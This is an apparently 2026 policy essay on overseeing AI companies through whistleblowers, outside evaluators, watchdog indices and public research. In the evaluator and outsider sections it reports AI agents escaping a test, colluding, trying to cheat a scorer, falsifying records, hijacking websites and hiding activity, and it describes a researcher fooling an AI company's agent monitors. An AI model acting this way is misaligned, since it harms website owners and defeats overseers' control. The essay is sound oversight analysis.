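The companies' representatives gave less informative answers when Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The answer was reasonable in principle, but it gave the Council nothing to check. The Council might have learned more by asking when OpenAI first noticed its agents' behaviour and whom it told.

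Menin has also sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after being reported, which the main federal proposals would not do. Whistleblowers would receive money only if the city had rules that AI companies could be fined for breaking, and the Council was still considering many of those rules.

### Staff campaigns in 2026

Staff had been organising before Coxon resigned. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some headlines described it as a call for a slowdown.

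The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. This support made the letter safe for employees to sign and more persuasive to officials, but an employee who signed the same letter as the chief executive didn't reveal any disagreement with the company.

OpenAI's staff confronted management over politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, and had planned to give the same amount again. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that he told staff in the autumn that he no longer intended to, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from employees. The two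 explanations are compatible, since objections from employees he needed were probably much of the distraction.

Like the Project Maven protesters, OpenAI's staff had a clear demand that management could meet with little sacrifice. OpenAI did not have to delay a model or give up revenue. A demand such as "don't train the next model until containment improves" would be harder to win, because the company would have to sacrifice far more and staff might disagree about when it had met the demand.

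At Anthropic, staff acted collectively mainly by publicly supporting Coxon, without agreeing on a demand. Google DeepMind's London staff were asking for something narrower, the removal of their non-disparagement clauses. If they succeed, later campaigns will be easier because former staff will be able to explain what they saw.

### Whether the warnings are alarmist or self-serving

Critics accuse the insiders of spreading panic. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain of "panic-inducing commentary", citing Coxon and Hubinger. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product could lead to their extinction. Some Democrats were also sceptical, and one senior member told Solender that people who make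 such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

The insiders' estimates vary widely. Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates refer to different events, so they don't directly contradict one another, and all of them are personal judgments.

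Such concerns also extend beyond people with a commercial interest in AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, many of them academics. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Even so, Coxon's fear is hard to dismiss as one employee's eccentricity, though his estimate is well above the median.

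Another charge is that warnings serve the companies, by making their products sound powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is a fair suspicion about executives. Investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion when Moreno wrote, so months of warnings had evidently not deterred them. The charge fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his Anthropic shares and left the industry. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of recklessness too.

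People's motives for making a claim matter less when outsiders can check it. Nobody can yet verify a 10% or a 50% chance of extinction, but either figure would justify the cost of secure test environments, so lawmakers can require them without settling the number. Lawmakers do need to know whether a company's environments are secure, and they can't learn that from Coxon's or Amodei's reputation. Someone who doesn't work for the company has to test the environments.

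## Outside evaluators with access to the company

An outside organisation can test a developer's systems only as much as the developer allows. An evaluator who can only query a finished model will learn different things from one who can read the company's incident logs.

### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends a model questions and sees only its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal workings, so the evaluator can retrain the model or look for abilities it doesn't normally show. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as training data, code and the company's own test results. It helps to divide these categories further when judging a company's conduct.

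| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What an evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Whether the public version gives dangerous help | Unreleased models and private uses |
| Unreleased model with safeguards off | What the model can do before the public gets it | Whether the company's security works |
| Weights | Abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out | How the company uses the model |
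| Internal records | What happened, and when staff noticed | Whatever nobody wrote down or the company left out |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem and why they went ahead | What people are afraid to say |

Suppose the engineer who is worried about an insecure test environment works for a company that has invited an evaluator to examine the same model. The evaluator could spend a month measuring how well the model hacks, and report the results accurately, without learning that the environment is insecure. The evaluator would need to see the network settings or talk to the engineer to find that out.

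Some evaluators have worked inside a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool them. Evaluators could not have learned any of this by questioning the public version of Claude.

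### Who selects, pays, informs and censors

Wide access is of little use if the evaluator has reasons to keep quiet about what it finds. Its independence depends on four things:

- **Selection.** A company that chooses its evaluator can avoid strict ones.
- **Payment.** An evaluator that lives on the company's fees may lose them after a harsh report.
- **Information.** A company that supplies all the evidence can supply a flattering sample.
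- **Censorship.** A company that edits the report can remove the worst finding.

A company that chooses which evaluation to publish can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five evaluators independently has an 80% chance of noticing. If someone outside the company assigns one of them at random, the chance of a clean report is 20%. If the company can privately try all five and publish only the most favorable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

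### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how evaluators are chosen and paid comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants, 233 were randomly assigned to the new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

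For plants under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of money from the plant.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
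4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed their readings to be accurate.

Independent teams also measured pollution at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

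Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the plant hadn't hired them. That makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest people or poor equipment.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which it was most likely to punish. Accurate reports might have changed much less if they had gone to an office without those powers.

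The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. A chimney's emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with a standard instrument, while two competent evaluators may disagree about what to measure in a model. An AI evaluator therefore has more room to be lenient without saying anything false, so I expect the choice of evaluator to matter at least as much as it does for pollution.

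### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

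The evaluators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it had responded.

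That same week METR had proposed a general procedure for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. At OpenAI the investigators could study the motives but not how training had produced them.

OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

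Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Agents experimented with falsifying their own records, although they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an evaluator who saw only models awaiting release would not have tested it.

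### How far the investigators could check OpenAI's evidence

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller one.

They then tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a strong method. If a company had withheld the agents behind 10% of the messages, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of those messages is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But the method can't detect gaps in the message records, which also came from OpenAI.

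The three investigators also had more material than they could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One of them didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that this agent was lying to them but couldn't rule it out. A model from another company would have been safer, if OpenAI's security rules could allow it.

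### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In exchange, the investigators could describe the terms of their work, and they state on the first page that OpenAI cut nothing important without an explanation in the text. OpenAI did limit them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100.

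METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed for the analysis. This is a much weaker financial tie than the fees Gujarat's plants paid their auditors, but METR does depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this, writing that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They said this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

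| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the evaluator | The plant | Random assignment | OpenAI |
| Who paid | The plant | A common pool | No fee; OpenAI supplied free use of its models |
| Who supplied the evidence | The auditor took measurements | The auditor took measurements | OpenAI, partly at METR's request |
| Who could censor | Nobody formally, but the plant could change auditors | Nobody | OpenAI, for non-public information |
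| Who repeated the work | Nobody, routinely | Technical staff from colleges | Nobody |

Commenters on the forum LessWrong were grateful for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* but angry about its terms. One wrote that it "would not have been called independent in any other industry". Another objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow.

The criticism is fair about the terms, but the report still contains findings that a company might not want to publish, such as the number of agents that joined the attack. It explains a great deal about why the agents misbehaved. Its main weakness is that it doesn't examine why people hadn't stopped them, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of that. On 27 June, the staff advised that stopping the suspicious activity was unnecessary. This advice fell within the dates OpenAI had set for the investigation,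 26 June to 13 July, but outside the seven questions.

Aviation accident investigators are in a better position. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel a manufacturer to produce records. It lets the manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, but the manufacturer has no part in writing the conclusions.

### OpenAI dismisses METR's main contact

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI accused them of mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures".

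Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also described on X what the company had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported Korbak's and Wang's accounts. Balesni's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers.

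| | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened a message by accident and reported this within minutes |

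OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies but did not describe them.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, citing their handling of information, or that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether anyone broke them, and whether the stated reason was the real one. In a post on X reported by ABC News, Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI's position on METR is also unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator,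 but Forlini found that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

OpenAI's account could be true even if all three acted in good faith. It had given METR access on condition that it could protect its technical secrets, and an employee who shared a training method without approval would have broken that condition. Korbak wrote publicly on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. That fits the company's claim that it tolerates criticism, though he lost his job about three weeks later.

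The researchers' account is plausible too. OpenAI had never run an investigation like this one, so detailed rules probably didn't exist from the start. An outside investigator could settle much of the dispute by reading the policy in force on the day of each alleged violation, the messages in question and any approval from a manager. OpenAI could publish the policy without accusing anybody.

The three also denied leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They said they had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

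Whoever is right, the next employee assigned to help an evaluator now has reason to be careful. If that employee answers only the question asked, the evaluator may never learn of a record it should have requested.

### Whether telling an evaluator is a protected disclosure

An employee who told METR about a danger would probably have no protection under American whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. California's general whistleblower law protects people even when reporting is part of their job, which would help someone in Korbak's position, but it too covers only reports to a public body or somebody suitable within the company.

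The federal bill might offer slightly more protection for reports to outside evaluators. It protects reports to colleagues with the power to act, and a lawyer could argue that an evaluator investigating on the company's behalf is in effect a colleague. That argument would be difficult to make about METR, because OpenAI did not employ it and it had no authority to stop anything.

The EU Whistleblower Directive offers a neater solution, because it allows a company to have an outside party run its internal reporting channel. If a company gave that role to its evaluator, a report to the evaluator about a breach of the AI Act would count as an internal report.

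Telling the right recipient would not be enough to protect the three researchers. Nothing they have published shows that Korbak told METR about a specific danger or violation, and ordinary technical discussion is not whistleblowing. Wang describes opening an email, not reporting anything. Balesni may have the best argument of the three, because he says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If he warned them that OpenAI was about to lose the ability to monitor its models, that warning went to people who could act on it. He would still have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, and that either the danger met the law's high threshold or he reasonably suspected a violation.

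Legislators could close the gap by adding evaluators to the list of recipients, for information relevant to the evaluators' review. Companies would worry that staff might hand over secrets the evaluator didn't need. That risk is smaller than with a journalist, since the evaluator has already agreed to keep secrets. An evaluator could also ask for a contract that forbids the company to punish staff for honest answers, but it would struggle to insist on one as long as the company can pick another evaluator.

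### Employee-like access

Koch reports that on 12 September, before the dismissals, Sam Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Korbak and colleagues describe the remark as a public commitment to ongoing access and ask OpenAI to keep it. Koch's version is weaker, because a company can praise an idea without setting a date for carrying it out.

"Access to the company" has no agreed definition. At a minimum, it should mean that evaluators can search internal records and approach staff without the company choosing the documents or the people. METR's investigators had a desk at OpenAI for a few days but still had to request each set of data.

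Permanent access would also protect sources, as routine inspections do, because an evaluator who reads logs every week can ask about one weekend without drawing attention to a source. But an outsider who works alongside the staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, and every extra person with access could leak information. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the first risk but increase the second.

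### The Massachusetts bill

Outside evaluation is still voluntary in the United States, although the accord that company heads signed at the White House in September includes a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

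According to the headline, Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI. Anthropic is presumably the more favourable, since it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It has already let a METR researcher work inside the company for weeks, so a legal requirement might change less for it than for a competitor with less experience of outside scrutiny.

A visit every four months would be much better than none, but it would often miss a particular dangerous test. If the engineer's test is two weeks away and visits begin about every 17 weeks, the chance that one begins in time is about 12%. An evaluator with continuous access would at least be there to receive the warning.

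If "hire" means that each developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the law will reproduce the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Massachusetts could instead have developers pay into a fund and let a public office assign evaluators from an approved list. A second evaluator could then repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating them would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

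Few organisations can do this work, so a random draw might include only three or four. That would still be enough to stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose last report it disliked. Cost is a weaker objection. At an invented but generous $2 million per evaluation, three a year would cost $6 million. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold at which California starts to treat a developer as large.

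## Monitoring by campaign groups, researchers and journalists

Campaign groups, academics and journalists don't need a developer's permission to examine it, so a developer can't replace the ones it dislikes. But they see only what the developer publishes, what its products do in public, and what victims or insiders tell them. They work in four main ways.

| Method | Input | Check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
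| Comparing promises with documents | Pledges, safety frameworks and reports on new models | Does a document show that the company did what it promised? | A score or a public accusation |
| Testing public models | An ordinary account | Does the model do something it should refuse, and can others reproduce it? | A report to the company, then a publication |
| Collecting incidents | News stories, victims' reports and traces on the public internet | Did it happen, and whose AI was involved? | A database entry or an investigation |
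| Cultivating sources | Conversations with insiders and leaked papers | Do a second source and the documents agree, and how does the company reply? | A news story |

### Scoring companies on their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well each had kept them:

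1. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws.
2. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports.
3. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.
4. A company's score was the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied.

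The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A score like this depends on what a company does and on what it publishes. Suppose one company carries out nine of ten promised measures but documents only four, while another carries out five and publishes policies on eight. The first scores 40% and the second 80%. A company can therefore raise its score by hiring someone to write policies, and the large developers can afford the most writers.

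Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. Many companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they didn't make any. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain its own agents during a test, so OpenAI's first place doesn't reflect the failures of 2026.

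The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence, including news reports and companies' answers to a survey, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the grades for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

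| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The experts could mark a company down for its conduct. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's legal action against a former director. However, nobody else can repeat the exercise. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C+ could mean that all seven experts roughly agreed or that they were far apart. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. Their advocacy might make the grades harsher overall but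 is less likely to affect which company comes first.

The index's most useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Monitors need to keep old versions of a company's promises to notice such changes, because the current version may look respectable.

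Some evidence suggests that indices help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology companies on users' rights. The researcher interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This is weaker evidence than a change in companies' behaviour would be.

### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

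The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, closely checked one of OpenAI's promises. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

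The group concluded that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. It alleged that this violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test for the ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of independent work.

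Anyone can read OpenAI's framework and judge what it required on the day of the release, and on this question OpenAI's position looks weak. A company that finds its framework ambiguous can clarify it before a launch, and SB 53 allows changes as long as the company publishes them with its reasons. Outsiders are less able to judge whether the model could work independently for long periods, because the evidence comes largely from tests that OpenAI ran itself. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

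### The legal risk of testing a public model

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the terms of service usually forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, which safety tests often have to attempt. The company can suspend a researcher's account mid-study. It might also sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under that act, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether a test for racial bias or dangerous medical advice counts as security research.

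Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to make two promises to people who do good-faith research and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A company would agree not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

Criminals could falsely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or at least offer an independent appeal. That would also stop a company from giving access only to researchers it expects to be friendly.

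A safe harbour protects researchers but does not ensure that anyone fixes the flaws they find. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, a normal interval in computer security. They had to arrange the disclosure themselves, and a less experienced team might have published at once or told nobody.

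*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard procedure, known as coordinated flaw disclosure:

1. The researcher completes a standard form that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes who could be harmed.
2. A coordination centre passes the report to every developer whose models may have the same flaw, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.
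3. The developers have an agreed period to fix it.
4. The researcher publishes the findings.

Some AI companies encourage outsiders to report flaws. At the end of 2024, the companies in Wang's study scored 34% on average for doing this, and eight of them scored zero. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to people who could reliably defeat the safeguards meant to prevent their models from helping with dangerous weapons. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's rewards for finding flaws now cover some catastrophic risks.

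These programmes are narrower than a safe harbour. A reward for defeating weapons safeguards does not help a researcher who studies whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. OpenAI's 2025 programme also required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their findings, so the company controlled what the public learned. Independent testing is most valuable when researchers can publish embarrassing results without the company's consent.

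### How outsiders found OpenAI's agents

Researchers made one of their most important discoveries of 2026 by searching the internet rather than testing a model. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were looking for signs of unauthorised AI agents. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that the agents had turned the site into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing.

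Von Arx, Byrd and their co-writers had several clues that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection with the company. Server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Each clue is fairly weak alone. For example, anyone can choose a username that suggests a connection with OpenAI.

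Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the incident to Reuters and said OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. The researchers could not have learned that from the wiki, and OpenAI could have denied an anonymous claim more easily if nobody had found the edits. Four people also told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and said it had disclosed relevant incidents. Within days, the story prompted OpenAI to admit that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

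More incidents became public over the next three weeks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found several of them by searching public records of web traffic.

| What the agents did | When | Made public | By whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over a German wiki | From May | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 14–18 weeks |
| Entered an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
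| Attacked other sites, including the data platform Data USA and a university library | Strong evidence of such activity from March | 23 September | Transluce | About six months for the earliest activity |
| Tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site | 17 June | 25 September | Transluce and The New York Times | 100 days |
| Used the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department in unauthorised ways | Summer | 25 September | The press; OpenAI confirmed it | Weeks or months |

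The dates for the first Transluce findings come from *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), and those for the Education Department come from *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites* (CNA, 2026) credits Bloomberg with a report on the other federal sites. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026), OpenAI then said that its agents had gained unauthorised access, while the agencies said that no private data had been exposed.

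The companies also deserve some credit. Lau and colleagues wrote that AI companies themselves disclosed the September breaches, and OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion into the Medicare site before the prime minister announced it. But OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for about eight weeks, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It then investigated for almost four weeks before emailing a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day but took another 11 days to contact OpenAI for details. Better monitoring would have saved the most time, but a proper address for urgent reports would also have helped.

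The German wiki's moderator noticed the problem long before the researchers did, and began deleting the agents' pages in June. The agents made backups. If there had been a well-known place for website owners to report strange agents, an investigator could have connected the moderator's complaint with others months earlier.

Transluce's work also provided a check on OpenAI's statements about itself. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models. Transluce found similar activity until at least 16 September. This suggests that either the controls had not fully worked or some of the agents belonged to someone else.

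Von Arx and Transluce could have found the activity even if everyone at OpenAI had stayed silent, but only because the agents left traces on public websites. If agents escape into a private network, outsiders may not know about it until the victim discloses it.

### What outsiders cannot settle without the company's records

The Medicare case also shows how hard it is to interpret such traces. The prime minister said the agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the site's archived code directed visitors to a page that required no login, so the agent may have just followed the site's instructions. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which could probably settle the matter.

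Outsiders also struggle to prove that nothing worse happened. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), investigators at the security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public evidence of the agents' activity. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

It can be unclear whose agents they were. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department's site carried a label beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. But Cable and colleagues did not confidently blame OpenAI for hacking attempts on Canada's national archive, although the tactics were consistent with earlier activity they had attributed to it. Their caution makes their other findings more credible, but a less careful group could easily accuse the wrong company.

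OpenAI could resolve many of these doubts by giving its logs to an independent investigator. Asked about the slow disclosures, Altman said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," according to Koch.

### Why incident counts mislead

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event under one entry. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database in 2024, up from 149 in 2023.

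That is a rise of 56%, but, as with hotline reports, the count can grow without any increase in harm. If 1,000 incidents happened each year and journalists covered 15% of them in the first year and 23% in the second, the annual count would rise from 150 to 230. More people also used AI in 2024, so the risk per user could have fallen even if the number of incidents rose.

Selective reporting distorts comparisons too. A fake video of a celebrity is more likely to make the news than a system that wrongly refuses people loans. A famous company attracts more reporters than an obscure one, and a company that publishes its own failures raises its incident count. The list of agent incidents above is almost entirely about OpenAI, partly because people were looking for its agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, a volunteer's post on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page described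 models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI trying to get past a US agency's website restrictions, though none was confirmed to have succeeded.

Two separate lists can give a better estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose outside investigators find 20 incidents, a company's internal review finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the incidents on the company's list. If they also found a third of all incidents, the total is about 60:

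20 × 30 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 remain unknown. The real number is probably higher, because noticeable incidents are likely to appear on both lists and less noticeable ones on neither. To make this estimate for OpenAI, researchers would need the complete list from its internal review.

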